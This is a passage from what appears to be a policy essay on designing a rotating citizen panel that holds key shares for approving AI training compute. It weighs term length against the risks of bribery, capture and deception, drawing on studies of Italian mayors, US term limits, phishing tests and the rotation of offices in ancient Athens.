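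An extra term added only about €3,400, or 0.6%, to the average project's cost of €540,000. The harm could be much greater if the same loss of independence led a keyholder to approve a dangerous training run.

Long-serving staff may also be a capture risk. In the study, a manager from the town's administration ran each auction, and newly elected mayors were more likely to replace that person. With each additional term a mayor served, the busiest manager's share of the auctions rose by about a fifth. If a panel replaced all its citizens every two years but kept the same secretary and technical adviser for ten, those two would be obvious people for companies to befriend, and every new member would depend on them.

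### Why the Italian results can't choose between 12 and 24 months

Italian mayors served four-year terms until 2000 and five-year terms after that. Both main comparisons measure the effect of a whole extra term. A mayor starting a second term has already served at least twice as long as a keyholder finishing a 24-month term. The results are good evidence that eight years carries more risk than four, but they don't show when the risk begins.

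Coviello and Gagliarducci also ran a simpler analysis by years in office. An extra 3.76 years was associated with 7.3% fewer bidders, which would be about 2% a year if the effect built up evenly. They tested for a curve in the relationship and found no sign of one. But a curve fitted to mayors with anything from a few months to well over a decade in office could easily miss a risk of capture that stays low in the first year and rises in the second. This analysis also doesn't correct for which mayors win re-election.

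Most mayors have probably met the local builders before they take office, sometimes at school. A citizen chosen by lottery has usually never met anyone from an AI company, so winning that person over should take longer. But an AI company would have far more at stake than a firm that resurfaces roads, and could assign several people to win the citizen over. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

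### The danger of a very short horizon

Short terms might also encourage corruption, because people about to lose power have little time left to profit from it. Campante, Chor and Do (2008), in *Instability and the Incentives for Corruption*, built a model in which security of office has two opposite effects. Leaders who expect to fall soon steal while they can. Leaders who expect to stay have less reason to hurry, but they are more attractive to bribe, because a company that pays for a licence wants them to be around to protect it. Corruption should then be higher among very insecure and very secure leaders than among those in between.

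Campante and colleagues compared how long each country's chief executives had typically stayed in power over 20 years with how corrupt experts and businesses thought the country was. In their fullest analyses, perceived corruption was lowest where leaders lasted about seven to nine years. On its own, though, tenure explained only about 3% of the variation in perceived corruption.

The study doesn't justify eight-year terms for citizen keyholders, because the harm at the insecure end of the U comes mainly from embezzlement, and keyholders have no budget to embezzle. The leaders in the study also faced removal at uncertain times, while a keyholder knows the leaving date from the first day. Keyholders might still be tempted to sell a vote in their last few weeks, when dismissal is no longer much of a threat.

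Gamboa-Cavazos, Garza-Cantú and Salinas (2006), in *The Organization of Corruption*, looked for the same pattern among Mexican state governors, who served fixed six-year terms and could not seek re-election. In a survey in early 2002, managers at nearly 4,000 firms estimated what share of revenue firms like theirs paid to senior officials to influence laws and regulations. The average answer was 3.27% in states where the governor had five or six years left, 2.85% where three or four years remained, and 3.57% where one or two remained. Payments to junior officials did not follow this pattern.

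The rise at the end is weaker evidence than it looks. No governor was in the fifth year of a term and only three were in the sixth, so the 3.57% figure comes from three states. More importantly, every governor with one year left had already served for five. The extra bribes could equally have come from a last-minute rush for money or from five years of growing friendship with local businesses. If every term has the same length, time served determines time remaining, so a survey taken at one moment can't separate their effects.

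The Italian data can separate them, because the reform let some mayors run again after the same number of terms that disqualified others. Mayors who could not run again attracted about 10% more bidders, and local firms won less often. Coviello and Gagliarducci suggest that these mayors still had careers to protect, since 46% later won another post in the same town, such as one on the council. Most keyholders would have no political career to protect, and some might hope for a job with one of the applicants. The Italian result shows that a final term need not be corrupt, but it doesn't guarantee that keyholders would behave as well.

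If members face a temptation near the end of their terms, shorter terms expose more of the panel to it. With one-year terms, six members are always in their final three months, compared with two under three-year terms. If all six were captured and refused a request, it would take only three more refusals to block it.

### Bribes large enough to need no relationship

An outsider with enough money may not need to build trust. A member who would never risk prison for a paid lecture might consider it for $2 million, even if the offer came from a stranger. At that price, bribing nine members would cost $18 million and bribing 16 would cost $32 million. Either sum could look reasonable to a company that expected to make billions from a model, or to a government that wanted to stop a rival.

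The parties can also reduce how much they need to trust each other, for example by agreeing on half the money before the vote and half afterwards. This works best if the briber can see how each member voted. If the panel publishes only its decision, a member can take the first payment, vote honestly and blame the others, much as Abbink's officials did with strangers. Publishing every vote makes members accountable to the public, but it also lets a briber check that a member voted as agreed. One compromise would be to publish individual votes a few years later.

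Shorter terms do little to prevent this kind of bribery. They may help the briber slightly, because more people pass through the panel. Over six years, one-year terms would bring in 144 citizens and three-year terms 48, and each newcomer gives the briber another chance to find somebody in serious debt.

The fear of exposure probably protects the panel better. If each member has a one in five chance of telling the authorities, an outsider who approaches nine members has an 87% chance of being reported at least once, and one who approaches 16 has a 97% chance. These figures assume that members decide separately whether to report, but they show why a high threshold helps even against somebody with unlimited money.

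Laboratory evidence suggests that penalties deter bribery better than appeals to the public interest. In the earlier experiment by Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, players almost entirely ignored the harm their bribery did to the other participants, but adding the 0.3% risk of losing everything reduced bribery significantly. *The Tragedy of Corruption* (Chen, Jiang and Villeval, 2016) tested a shared danger instead, in which the whole group risked failure once enough officials had taken bribes. The honest officials still disappeared over time. Keyholders could reason the same way, since each can say that one signature out of 16 will not decide anything. A serious personal penalty, with a reward for reporting attempted bribes, would give them a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on what the others do.

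### How long is too long

No one has measured the rate of capture directly, so the best anyone can do is try plausible rates. The table below assumes that outsiders win over either 10% or 30% of the remaining honest members each year, starting on the day each member joins. It also assumes that members are captured independently and that all captured members work together to reach the blocking number of nine.

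| Term | Average number captured at 10% a year | Chance of nine or more | Average number captured at 30% a year | Chance of nine or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | under 0.1% | 3.8 | under 1% |
| 18 months | 1.8 | under 0.1% | 5.4 | about 6% |
| 2 years | 2.4 | under 0.1% | 6.8 | about 21% |
| 3 years | 3.4 | about 0.3% | 9.3 | about 64% |

Any of these terms would be safe at the slower rate, so the panel could choose whichever gave it the most competent members. At the faster rate, even the shortest workable term of 18 months is uncomfortably long, and three years would be far too long.

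The table probably overstates the risk at the faster rate because it leaves out the time outsiders need to build a relationship with a member. Suppose outsiders cannot capture a member during the first 12 months and then succeed at a rate of 30% a year. The chance that they hold nine seats is then negligible with two-year terms and only one or two per cent with three-year terms. So the length of the delay matters at least as much as the speed of capture afterwards. The panel can lengthen the delay by banning private contact with applicants and by keeping members' names confidential for as long as possible.

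A delay of about a year seems plausible for citizens who start with no ties to the industry, but this is a guess. On that basis, two years is a sensible maximum term for a new panel. Three years would be defensible if the panel also drew a fresh sub-panel for each request and replaced its senior staff regularly. Beyond three years, the discouraging Italian evidence starts to apply more directly.

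## Whether new members are easier to mislead

Short terms give companies less time to win members over, but they also make more of the panel new at any moment. Short terms might not deter a company with a dangerous request, since deceiving a new member could be quicker than winning anyone over.

New members may be easier to mislead because they don't yet know what a normal request looks like and have no memory of earlier deceptions. They also have to ask somebody what an unfamiliar phrase such as "extended evaluation" means, and can't easily tell a fair explanation from a slanted one.

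Nobody has tested whether new keyholders are easier to mislead. The fullest evidence comes from US state legislatures, where term limits replaced many experienced members with new ones. The most direct evidence comes from companies that send their own staff simulated phishing emails.

### What lobbyists and legislators reported

Between 1990 and 2000, 21 US states passed laws limiting how long state legislators could serve. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011) counts 15 states where the limits survived, most commonly at eight years per chamber. Turnover rose sharply in some of them. In Michigan's lower house, 60% of members were new in 1998.

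Even the strictest of these limits, six years, is much longer than the terms a compute panel would consider. The studies therefore compare legislatures with few veterans to legislatures with many. They can't show how a person changes between the third and twelfth months in office.

In *Lobbyists' Views on Term Limits*, Moncrief and Thompson (2001) surveyed lobbyists in five states with term limits, soon after the limits began to force legislators out. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why clout of lobbyists is growing*, 74% of the lobbyists thought legislators knew less about the issues than before, and more than 60% thought interest groups had gained influence. In California, where 32 of the 80 members of the Assembly were new, lobbyists had become informal tutors on subjects from the tax code to federal welfare funds.

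There are reasons to discount this apparent support for the worry. Wiens, an editor at the Hawaiian news site Civil Beat, adds that only about half of the lobbyists thought their own group had gained influence. Lobbyists presumably know more about their own successes than about others', so the lower figure is probably the better guide. The survey also came early in the use of term limits. In a longer paper, *On the Outside Looking In*, Moncrief and Thompson note that before the 2000 elections only California and Maine had replaced nearly all the members of a chamber through term limits.

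Later research was more mixed. According to Wiens's summary of Kousser's book on term limits, lobbyists admitted that they now wrote more bills themselves, but an observer of the California capitol pointed out that lobbyists no longer knew all the players. A 2011 study of legislators' perceptions, also cited by Wiens, found no statistical difference in the influence of special interests between states with and without term limits. The Cato Institute, a think tank sympathetic to term limits, concludes that the limits did not strengthen interest groups, state bureaucracies or legislative staff.

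All of this research on influence relies heavily on opinions, which are a poor way to detect deception. If a lobbyist misleads a legislator, the legislator doesn't know it and so can't report it in a survey, and the lobbyist has little reason to admit it.

### Less friendship, more dependence

*K Street on main* (Strickland and Crosson, 2022) looked at whom interest groups hired rather than at opinions. Lobbyists with many clients usually attract them by knowing powerful legislators personally. If turnover breaks up those relationships, states with more new legislators should have fewer such lobbyists.

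A study of lobbying in the American states used official lists of lobbyists and their clients from 1986 to 2013. For each state and year, it divided the number of pairs of clients that shared a lobbyist by the number of possible pairs. A state with 100 clients has 4,950 possible pairs, so if 248 of them shared a lobbyist, it would score about 0.05. If the proportion of new legislators in that state rose from 10% to 40%, the study's model predicts that the number of shared pairs would fall to about 181. States with term limits also scored lower than similar states without them.

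If interest groups hired these lobbyists mainly for their expertise, turnover should have had the opposite effect, because new legislators need more explanation. Strickland and Crosson's result is therefore good evidence that turnover makes personal connections less valuable. It doesn't show that new legislators are harder to mislead, because a list of clients doesn't record whether the lobbyists told the truth. Strickland and Crosson suggest that turnover may disrupt particular relationships while making lobbyists in general more influential as sources of information.

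Niemi and Rulison also say that new legislators tend to be more suspicious of lobbyists than their predecessors were, but have to rely on them more for information about policy. The claim about suspicion seems plausible, although the evidence for it is fairly thin. Strickland and Crosson's only example is a news story about some new Florida legislators who skipped a welcome party held by special interests.

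A friendly company representative can influence a keyholder only after the two have got to know each other, and loses that influence when the keyholder leaves. But a well-written technical note can influence any member who has no better source of information, including one who joined yesterday and ignores the representative's calls.

New members need a way to check what they read more than they need a warning about lobbyists. Suspicion doesn't help them identify which sentence in an application is false. A member who distrusts everything can only refuse everything, and if nine members did that, all of the panel's work would stop.

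The tobacco industry appears to have adapted to legislative term limits. According to SourceWatch's *Government Affairs Objectives*, Philip Morris complained in an internal 1996 report that term limits reduced the power of lobbyists, who could previously "develop contacts and groom" members' attitudes. But *Term limits and the tobacco industry* (Apollonio, Glantz and Bero, 2014) examined internal industry documents and campaign contributions from 1988 to 2002 and concluded that term limits appear to have increased the industry's access to legislators. This finding concerns access rather than deception, and keyholders would have no campaigns to fund. Still, the industry was rich and had a long record of misleading the public, and turnover did not stop it from reaching legislators.

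Companies also seem to think newcomers are worth approaching early. In Mexico, officials interviewed for *The Perfect Storm* said the tobacco industry had offered newly elected policymakers gifts, vacations and financial support if they would reject new tobacco controls. The attempt failed, which the interviewees credited to the governing party's majority on the health committee, so the episode is weak evidence of how well newcomers resist on their own.

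A compute panel might depend on applicants for information more than a legislature depends on lobbyists. When a tobacco company misleads a legislator, a health charity can contradict it because the facts are public. Part of an application for compute would be secret, and the applicant might be the only party that fully understood it. The panel would have to rely on its own technical staff to challenge misleading claims.

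### Whether inexperienced legislators check less

A keyholder's job is more like reviewing other people's proposals than writing laws. In *Adapting to Term Limits*, Cain and Kousser (2004) studied how California's legislature reviewed bills before and after its term limits took effect. They followed 1,920 bills through four sessions and found that committees in both chambers had become much less likely to stop a bill. They also found that screening and amending both clearly declined in two Assembly committees after first-term members began to chair them.

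The legislature also sent government agencies far fewer requests for information to follow up the annual budget. It ordered fewer audits, and their scope was narrower. This is worrying for a compute panel, because asking for more information is a puzzled keyholder's main option short of refusing.

However, the ballot measure that introduced term limits in California also cut the legislature's spending, and the expert non-partisan staff lost the most. Those cuts probably caused some of the decline in checking. Niemi and Rulison attribute the reduced oversight of agencies in term-limited states largely to inexperience, but the two causes are hard to separate in California.

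New members do not seem to have become less capable. Cain and Kousser compared the members who entered the Assembly in 1986 with those who entered in 1996 by the share of each member's bills that passed. The two groups did about equally well in their first year and improved at about the same rate. This suggests that the legislature checked less because it had fewer experienced members and staff, not because its newcomers were worse than earlier ones. But getting bills passed takes a different skill from noticing what is wrong with someone else's, so the comparison is only limited evidence.

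Legislators who attended a new course on rules and procedure were no more likely to get their bills passed, though their bills were shorter and changed more sections of the law. A course for keyholders would have to teach them to find faults in applications, and nobody should assume it works until someone has tested it.

Newcomers depend on long-serving officials as well as lobbyists. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Limits* quotes a legislator-turned-lobbyist who often went directly to agency officials because the officials could outlast everyone else. They also knew history that the legislators didn't. The article found little evidence that legislative staff had used turnover to impose their own views, but staff turnover was often as high as turnover among legislators. The result might be different for a panel whose staff stayed for ten years.

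For *Limiting More Than Terms* (2024), Hardwick surveyed 793 heads of state agencies in 2016 and analysed the 110 complete responses, so the respondents may not be typical. Legislators in term-limited states had about as much contact with agency heads as legislators elsewhere, but sought significantly less information from them. If a panel met its technical staff as often as ever but asked them fewer questions, counting their meetings would not reveal the problem.

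In *Experts, Amateurs, and Bureaucratic Influence in the American States*, Boushey and McGrath (2016) compared the number of rules that state agencies proposed between 1990 and 2010, nearly 300,000 in all, with the gap in pay between senior officials and legislators. They used pay as a rough measure of expertise, reasoning that better-paid jobs attract more capable people and let them spend more time on the work. When the gap widened by $1,000, agencies proposed slightly more than one extra rule a year. In Louisiana, where the gap varied from about $46,000 to $97,000, the difference amounted to almost 60 rules.

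Term limits themselves had no general effect in the same study, although proposed rules increased in Arizona and Ohio in the year their limits first took effect. Boushey and McGrath warn that the limits differ so much between states that an average could hide real effects. An agency can also write more rules without deceiving anyone. Still, the study suggests that a reviewing body's dependence on outside experts has more to do with its resources than with how long its members stay. If the same is true of a compute panel, paying members properly and hiring independent technical advisers could protect newcomers better than an extra year in office.

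The Cato Institute maintains that first-term legislators tend to ask bureaucrats tougher questions than their predecessors did. That could well be true in hearings, where newcomers have no friendships to protect. But it is hard to reconcile with the fall in written requests and audits in California, unless the newcomers asked fewer but tougher questions.

### Phishing tests

Phishing uses fraudulent messages to get people to reveal a password, open a harmful file or approve something they shouldn't. Many companies send harmless imitations to their own employees and record who falls for them. Unlike the research on legislatures, these tests use messages that the sender knows are false.

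Canadian HR Reporter's *Survey highlights importance of IT security training from day one* describes data from the training company CybeReady in which about 20% of workers in their first six months clicked on phishing emails, compared with about 10% of veterans. Keepnet's *2025 New Hires Phishing Susceptibility Report* used test results from 237 organisations and counted anyone employed for 90 days or less as new. Help Net Security's *71% of new hires click on phishing emails within 3 months* reports that the new employees were 44% more likely to fall for a scam.

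The 71% in that title looks inconsistent with CybeReady's 20%, but the 20% could be a rate per message and the 71% the share of employees who fell for at least one of several messages. An employee who falls for one message in five has a 74% chance of falling for at least one of six. The gap between new and experienced staff is more informative than either figure, and both companies found a substantial one.

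The explanations match the worry about keyholders quite closely. A new employee who gets a message about resetting a password for a program may not know that the organisation doesn't use it. New staff also want to make a good impression. *New Keepnet Study Shows New Employees Highly Vulnerable to Phishing Attacks*, in Journal of Cyber Policy, reports that messages imitating the chief executive succeeded 45% more often with new employees. A new keyholder might similarly hesitate to question a message that seemed to come from the panel's chair.

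Both companies sell security training, so they benefit when new employees look vulnerable. The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit of experience. New employees are probably younger and more junior on average, and some of those who keep clicking may lose their jobs before they become veterans. Veterans have also usually taken the same company's tests before, so part of their advantage may come from recognising a test.

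A phishing message also takes only a few seconds to read, and the employee has nobody to discuss it with. The tests are therefore a good guide to the signing stage, where an attacker might tell a member to use a replacement device, but a weaker guide to the panel's discussion of an application, which might last for hours.

Even so, the effect is unlikely to disappear completely in slower decisions. The gap between new and experienced employees appears in data from two competing firms, both of which measured behaviour rather than opinions. New keyholders are probably easier to deceive for at least the first three months, especially about what is normal.

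### What this does to a panel's vote

The harm depends on how many newcomers the panel has and on whether its members talk to each other. Suppose an application contains a flaw that each experienced member has a 50% chance of noticing and each member in their first six months has a 25% chance. The newcomers then miss it one and a half times as often as the others, which is close to the ratio in Keepnet's data. Suppose also that members vote without discussion, and that those who notice the flaw vote to refuse the application while the rest vote to approve it.

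| Term | Members still learning | Chance of at least nine refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 | 58% |
| 18 months | 8 | 74% |
| 2 years | 6 | 80% |
| 3 years | 4 | 85% |

A panel of only experienced members would stop the request 92% of the time, and a panel of only newcomers would stop it just 12% of the time. Replacing everyone at once would therefore be very dangerous. On a mixed panel, longer terms bring diminishing gains. Going from one year to 18 months adds 16 percentage points, but going from two years to three adds only five.

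Discussion would change these numbers far more than term length does. If members discuss the application first, a member who notices the flaw can point it out to the other 23. Even with one-year terms, the chance that nobody notices is less than one in 100,000 under the same assumptions. The panel then fails only if the person who noticed stays quiet or the others don't listen. A newcomer is probably more likely to stay quiet, so the chair could ask the newest members to speak first.

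That figure is much too optimistic for real deception, because members all read the same papers and so don't make their mistakes independently. If the applicant has left the important fact out of the application and the staff haven't found it, 24 veterans might do no better than 24 newcomers. The veterans' only advantage would be a better chance of noticing that something was missing.

### When experienced members stop checking

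Experience is only useful if members still pay attention, and the Florida restaurant inspections suggest that familiarity can make people less careful.

In a survey described in Beauceron Security's *New Research Shows Why Employees Click On Phishing Emails*, employees attributed about 22% of their clicks on test messages to being on autopilot and 16% to rushing. Half of all clicks came from messages that looked legitimate or resembled something the employee was expecting. The company doesn't break these figures down by length of service, so they don't show that longer-serving employees are easier to mislead.

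The last figure does suggest a way to deceive experienced members in particular. Suppose the panel's staff really do replace the signing devices every January. An attacker who sends a false replacement notice that month exploits a routine that only experienced members know. A newcomer who has never seen such a notice might be more inclined to ask about it.

Long service may also teach members less about spotting deception than one would hope. Psychologists have generally found that people are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truth by watching someone speak, and that police officers do little better than students. One likely reason is that officers seldom find out which of their judgements were wrong. Keyholders would have the same problem, because a misleading application that the panel approves may never come to light, and the members who voted for it will then remember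 it as a normal one.

Real deceptions might also be too rare to learn from. If one application in 100 is misleading and the panel receives four a month, a member on an 18-month term will see 72 applications, with a 48% chance that none is misleading. With a three-year term, the chance is still 24%. Longer terms teach members what a normal request looks like, but they are a slow and unreliable way to learn about deceptive ones.

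Employees who make a mistake in a phishing test usually find out within seconds. Beauceron Security reports that employees clicked 62% less often in the six months after its survey and the accompanying training than in the year before. Keepnet reports a smaller improvement, a 30% reduction in risk at organisations that used tailored tests and training. Both are companies' claims about their own products, but fast feedback is a sensible explanation for at least part of the improvement. Fast feedback would probably help members at both the start and the end of their terms.

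### How an overseer could tell

An overseer, such as an inspector who reports to a court or a legislature, could start by comparing how often new and experienced members approve the same requests. Every member votes on every request, so a difference can't come from newcomers getting easier cases. If members in their first six months approved 95% of requests and the others approved 88%, the overseer would have reason to look further.

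An overseer who looked only at approval rates could easily be misled. Deceived newcomers and long-serving members captured by a developer would both approve too much, so if both problems were present, the two groups might have identical approval rates and the panel would look healthy. Newcomers might also refuse more often because they feel unsure, which would hide the cases in which someone had fooled them.

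Planted requests are a better test. The overseer could alter one important fact in an old application and submit it under a plausible company name, after making sure that no data centre would act on the signatures. Before any discussion, each member would privately record whether the request looked acceptable and why. Otherwise, an experienced member might point out the flaw in the meeting, and everybody would appear to have caught it.

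With 18-month terms and one planted request a month, a year would produce 96 judgements by new members and 192 by experienced ones. If new members missed the flaw 75% of the time and experienced members 50%, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. A difference of ten percentage points would be much harder to establish and would take at least a year and a half of testing. Some planted requests will be harder to spot than others, so the overseer should use several kinds of flaw.

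The overseer also needs to know how often members object to honest requests. Someone who objects to everything will catch every planted false request but be useless as a keyholder. Newcomers who object to 40% of the false requests and 5% of the honest ones are probably reading carefully but missing things, while newcomers who object to 40% of both are guessing.

Tracking members' results over their time in office would help to identify the cause. If members miss many planted requests at first but catch up by the sixth month, they were inexperienced, and a period of supervised learning before they receive a key share would help. If they never catch up, the training is poor or the papers don't contain enough information. If they improve for a year and then get worse, they have probably stopped checking. The overseer should both follow the same people over time and compare new and old members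 on one date, because applications will change as AI does.

The overseer could also check whether newcomers depend too much on one adviser. Half of each intake, chosen at random, could receive the technical briefing from one adviser and the other half from another. If the two halves regularly voted differently on the same requests, the adviser would be influencing their votes. Intakes would be small, so a clear answer would take a few years.

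Companies' behaviour might provide a quicker warning. An applicant who believed newcomers were easy to mislead would hold back a doubtful request until just after a large intake. The overseer could compare the dates of withdrawn, resubmitted and later discredited applications with the dates members joined. It could also easily record how many written questions each member asks. A fall after an intake would be an early sign of the problem that California's legislature had.

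## How Athens combined one-day and one-year offices with expertise

In the fourth century BC, the Athenians replaced most of their officials every year and their chief keyholder every day. Most of these men were new to their posts, yet they ran a navy, a silver coinage and complicated public finances. They managed this partly by limiting what any newcomer could do alone and partly by leaving much of the skilled work to other people.

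Most of the detail comes from *The Athenian Constitution*, by Aristotle or possibly one of his pupils. It describes the rules in force in the 330s and 320s BC but contains much less about how well people followed them.

### A keyholder for one day

Each year a lottery chose 500 citizens for the Council, fifty from each of the city's ten tribes. The Council met every day except holidays and prepared all the business of the Assembly, the mass meeting of citizens. Each tribe's fifty councillors took charge in turn, the first four groups for 36 days each and the other six for 35, which adds up to the 354 days of a lunar year.

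Another lottery picked one of the fifty as president for a night and a day. He kept the state seal and the keys to the sanctuaries that held the city's treasure and public records. He and a third of his colleagues, whom he chose, had to stay in the Tholus, the building where the fifty ate. Nobody could be president twice, so in any year 354 of the 500 councillors, or about 71%, held the keys for a day.

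Anyone hoping to bribe the president could not know who he would be until the draw, and then had only a day to reach a man with about sixteen colleagues around him. The president could have let in a thief or sealed a forged document, but he could not approve a treaty or a payment by himself, which limited what a bribe could gain. The fifty set the agenda together. When the Council or the Assembly met, the president drew nine other councillors by lot, one from each of the tribes not in charge, and then drew one of the nine to chair the meeting. Those nine put the questions and declared the results.

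His job was therefore mostly custody, whereas a compute keyholder would both guard a key share and judge requests. The Athenian example supports very short terms much better for guarding a key than for judging requests. Even for guarding, the comparison is imperfect, because the next inventory would reveal a missing gold statue, but someone who copied a cryptographic key would leave the original in place. Passing one key between 354 people a year would be safe only if nobody could extract it from its device.

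### One-year posts and the exceptions

Dozens of boards worked under the Council, many with ten members, one from each tribe. Athens filled most of them by lottery. The boards awarded public contracts, received the city's revenue, repaired temples and checked traders' weights. According to Aristotle, a man could hold a military post any number of times and sit on the Council twice, but could hold no other post more than once. He could take a different post in another year, so he could gain a good deal of experience of government without repeating a job.

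Some officials chosen by lot served for longer than a year. The ten commissioners who organised the Panathenaic games served for four years, presumably because the Great Panathenaia was held every fourth year. The Athenians were evidently willing to let ordinary citizens serve longer when the work had a longer cycle.

The Assembly filled posts that needed unusual skill by election. It elected ten generals each year and could re-elect them without limit, but it also voted ten times a year on whether they were doing their duty. A general who lost one of these votes went on trial, and returned to his post if the court acquitted him. The Assembly also elected the master-builders of warships, the trainers who taught young men to fight, and a superintendent of springs.

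In *Politics*, Aristotle gives a reason for choosing officials in these different ways. He says a city should choose a general for skill, because few people have military skill, but a steward for honesty, because everyone has the knowledge a steward needs. A compute keyholder acts as a steward when guarding a key share. Judging a request takes more knowledge, though probably much less than commanding an army, if ordinary people can learn to do it in about six months.

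### The treasurers who became too powerful

The Assembly also elected a few financial officers, whose history is probably the most useful part of the Athenian case for anyone designing a panel. They included the military treasurer and those in charge of the theoric fund, which originally helped citizens attend festivals. They served "from one Panathenaic festival to the next", which could mean one year or four, because Athens held the festival every year and a grander version every fourth year.

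The phrase more likely means one year. Rhodes (2013) notes in *The Organization of Athenian Public Finance* that a fifth-century decree used almost the same phrase to define a year. Aristotle also states explicitly that the games commissioners served for four years, and he could have said the same about the treasurers if they had too.

The evidence on re-election is clearer for the earlier period. In *διοίκησις* (2007; the title is Greek for "administration"), Rhodes argues that two politicians, Eubulus and Diophantus, created the theoric fund and its treasurer in the late 350s. The treasurer could stand for re-election. He held the city's surplus money and seems to have joined the Council in supervising the financial boards chosen by lot. The orator Aeschines later claimed that holders of the post had controlled almost the whole administration of the city. He was arguing a case in court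 and may have exaggerated, but other Athenians evidently shared some of the worry about the post's power.

In the 330s a law proposed by Hegemon apparently replaced the single treasurer with a board of ten. It also gave the military treasurer a share in supervising the other boards, and barred anyone from holding the theoric post or any similar one for more than four years. A four-year limit on a one-year post makes sense only if people could hold it more than once. This seems to conflict with Aristotle's statement that nobody could repeat a civilian post except membership of the Council, so the rule after Hegemon's law remains uncertain.

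| Post | Chosen by | Length of service | Could the same man return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| President of the fifty | Lottery | A night and a day | No |
| Councillor | Lottery | One year | Once |
| Most civilian boards | Lottery | One year | No |
| Games commissioner | Lottery | Four years | No |
| General | Vote | One year | Yes, without limit |
| Theoric treasurer, before Hegemon's law | Vote | Probably one year | Yes |
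| Theoric board, after Hegemon's law | Vote | Probably one year | Probably, up to four years in all |

Hegemon's law did not keep financial influence out of the hands of single officials for long. In about 336 the Athenians created another powerful financial post. Lycurgus held it first, for about four years, and then his friends succeeded him. Rhodes finds the post's formal powers far from clear, but Lycurgus and his friends seem to have had general oversight of the city's finances. A term limit does little to disperse power if the departing official's friends can take over. A lottery prevents this, because departing members cannot influence who comes next.

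The theoric treasurer stayed on while the boards he supervised changed every year, which would have put him in a strong position even if he was honest. His closest equivalent on a compute panel would be a long-serving technical adviser.

### Checks before, during and after a term

All Athenian officials had to pass a public examination before they took office. Examiners asked the nine archons, who were among the senior magistrates, about their parents, grandparents and family tomb. They also asked whether the archons treated their parents well, had paid their taxes and had served on military campaigns. Any citizen could then accuse the candidate. Rhodes points out that the examination tested whether a man was a citizen in good standing, not whether he could do the job. The equivalent for a citizen panel with authority over AI compute would be a check for serious debts or links to AI companies.

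Ten times a year, ten councillors audited officials' accounts and the Assembly voted on whether to keep the officials in their posts. After leaving office, every official had to submit final accounts to another set of auditors, who took the accounts before a court. If an official passed, any citizen still had three days to bring a further charge to an examiner who sat in public during market hours.

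An Athenian official convicted of embezzlement or bribery had to pay ten times the amount, so a bribe stopped being profitable once the chance of conviction passed 10%. The fine deters less when the bribe is very large. A keyholder who took $2 million would owe $20 million, which hardly anyone could pay, so a modern panel would need the threat of prison as well.

These checks relied on knowing what each official had received. The ten treasurers of Athena, chosen by lottery every year, took over the goddess's statue, the gold figures of Victory and the temple's money in front of the Council. In a surviving inscription, the treasurers of 429/428 BC recorded what they had taken over from their predecessors. New treasurers had a strong reason to count carefully, since they would later have to answer for anything missing. Besides limiting corruption, replacing the treasurers every year meant that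 the property was counted again at each handover. In the *Politics*, Aristotle recommends going further, by handing over public money in front of all the citizens and leaving copies of the accounts with several groups.

The Athenians also gave short-serving officials a reason to care about work that outlasted their term. The Council oversaw the building of new warships and normally received a reward for it the following year, but it got nothing if the builders had not delivered the finished ships to the next Council. A compute panel could similarly hold back part of each member's pay until a year after they leave, when some of their mistakes might have come to light.

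Short terms and these checks did not stop people from suspecting corruption. The Council, whose 500 members served for one year, used to choose the plans for public buildings. The Athenians gave that job to a jury drawn by lot because they thought the Council had shown favouritism. Aristotle also approves of moving judicial powers from the Council to the people at large, arguing that money and influence corrupt small bodies more easily than large ones. By his reasoning, a panel of 24 would be easier to corrupt than the Council was.

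The juries were better protected against rigging than the Council. Even a private lawsuit went to 201 or 401 jurors, and officials assigned them to courtrooms by lot on the day. Each juror carried a staff in the colour of the assigned court, so anyone who entered the wrong one stood out. A lottery also picked the people who hung up the jurors' name tickets, so that nobody could do that job regularly and learn to tamper with it. These precautions were aimed at the kind of rigging that later appeared in Madagascar's port, and a panel that draws sub-panels by lot could borrow them.

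### The people who stayed

Athens also chose the clerks who looked after its documents by lot, so they could not provide much continuity. One kept the Assembly's resolutions and checked copies of official papers, and another checked copies of the laws. The Athenians had once elected the first clerk and had chosen distinguished men, so they may have decided that records could be trustworthy without an eminent person in charge.

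Athens relied on good filing and on people who stayed in their posts. When a citizen owed the city money in instalments, an official wrote the details on a whitened tablet, with separate tablets for different payment dates. On the day a payment fell due, the keeper of the tablets took out only the tablets for that date, so that nobody could cross off a debt early. In the English translation of Aristotle, this keeper is "the public clerk", but Ismard (2014), in *The Single Body of the City*, cites the passage as evidence of public slaves working in the archives.

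Public slaves belonged to the city rather than to a private owner. *Paulin Ismard* (Hunt 2016), a review of Ismard's book on them, gives the book's estimate of 1,000 to 2,000 public slaves for 30,000 to 40,000 male citizens. The slaves worked as secretaries to the Council, accountants, prison assistants and a kind of police, and had to be able to find a particular decree in the city's archive. A slave named Eucles appears in the same role in two inscriptions from Eleusis a few years apart, so he seems to have served longer than the rules allowed most citizen officials to.

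The slave who tested coins did the work closest to a technical check on an applicant's claims. Under a law of 375/4 BC, he examined coins that people presented as Athenian silver. If a coin was a foreign imitation made of good silver, he returned it to its owner, who could use it. If it was bronze or lead under a thin layer of silver, he cut it in half and dedicated it to a shrine. The law also told the Council to appoint another tester for the harbour, and to buy one if no public slave was suitable. The Athenians used a lottery to choose the men who guarded their treasure, but not to choose the coin testers.

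Ismard (2017) argues that Athenian government depended on these skilled slaves, and that citizens could share power equally because the experts had no right to political power. Hunt admires the book but thinks it draws too sharp a line between ancient and modern politics. Pericles, for example, argued from detailed knowledge of Athens' money and manpower, so expertise could help a citizen to lead. Even with that correction, Athens does not prove that amateurs can run a complicated government by themselves.

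No modern panel could or should copy Athens in relying on slaves for continuity. The city could have its slaves whipped, and they could not leave for a better job. A modern panel would rely on free advisers, who could leave, and some of their best job offers would come from the companies whose requests they examine.

### Aristotle and the case for experience

Aristotle argues in the *Politics* that "it is not easy for a person to do any great harm" in a short tenure, while long possession of office leads to tyranny. He is discussing states where a fairly large group of equals shares power, and he mentions limiting offices to six months so that everyone gets a turn. The danger is that an official or a leading family uses a long term to become too strong to remove.

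That argument applies only to harm that takes time to build up, such as a friendship with a company. A keyholder can sign a request for a dangerous training run on the first day of a term, and that signature counts as much as a veteran's. The panel guards against this by requiring 15 other signatures.

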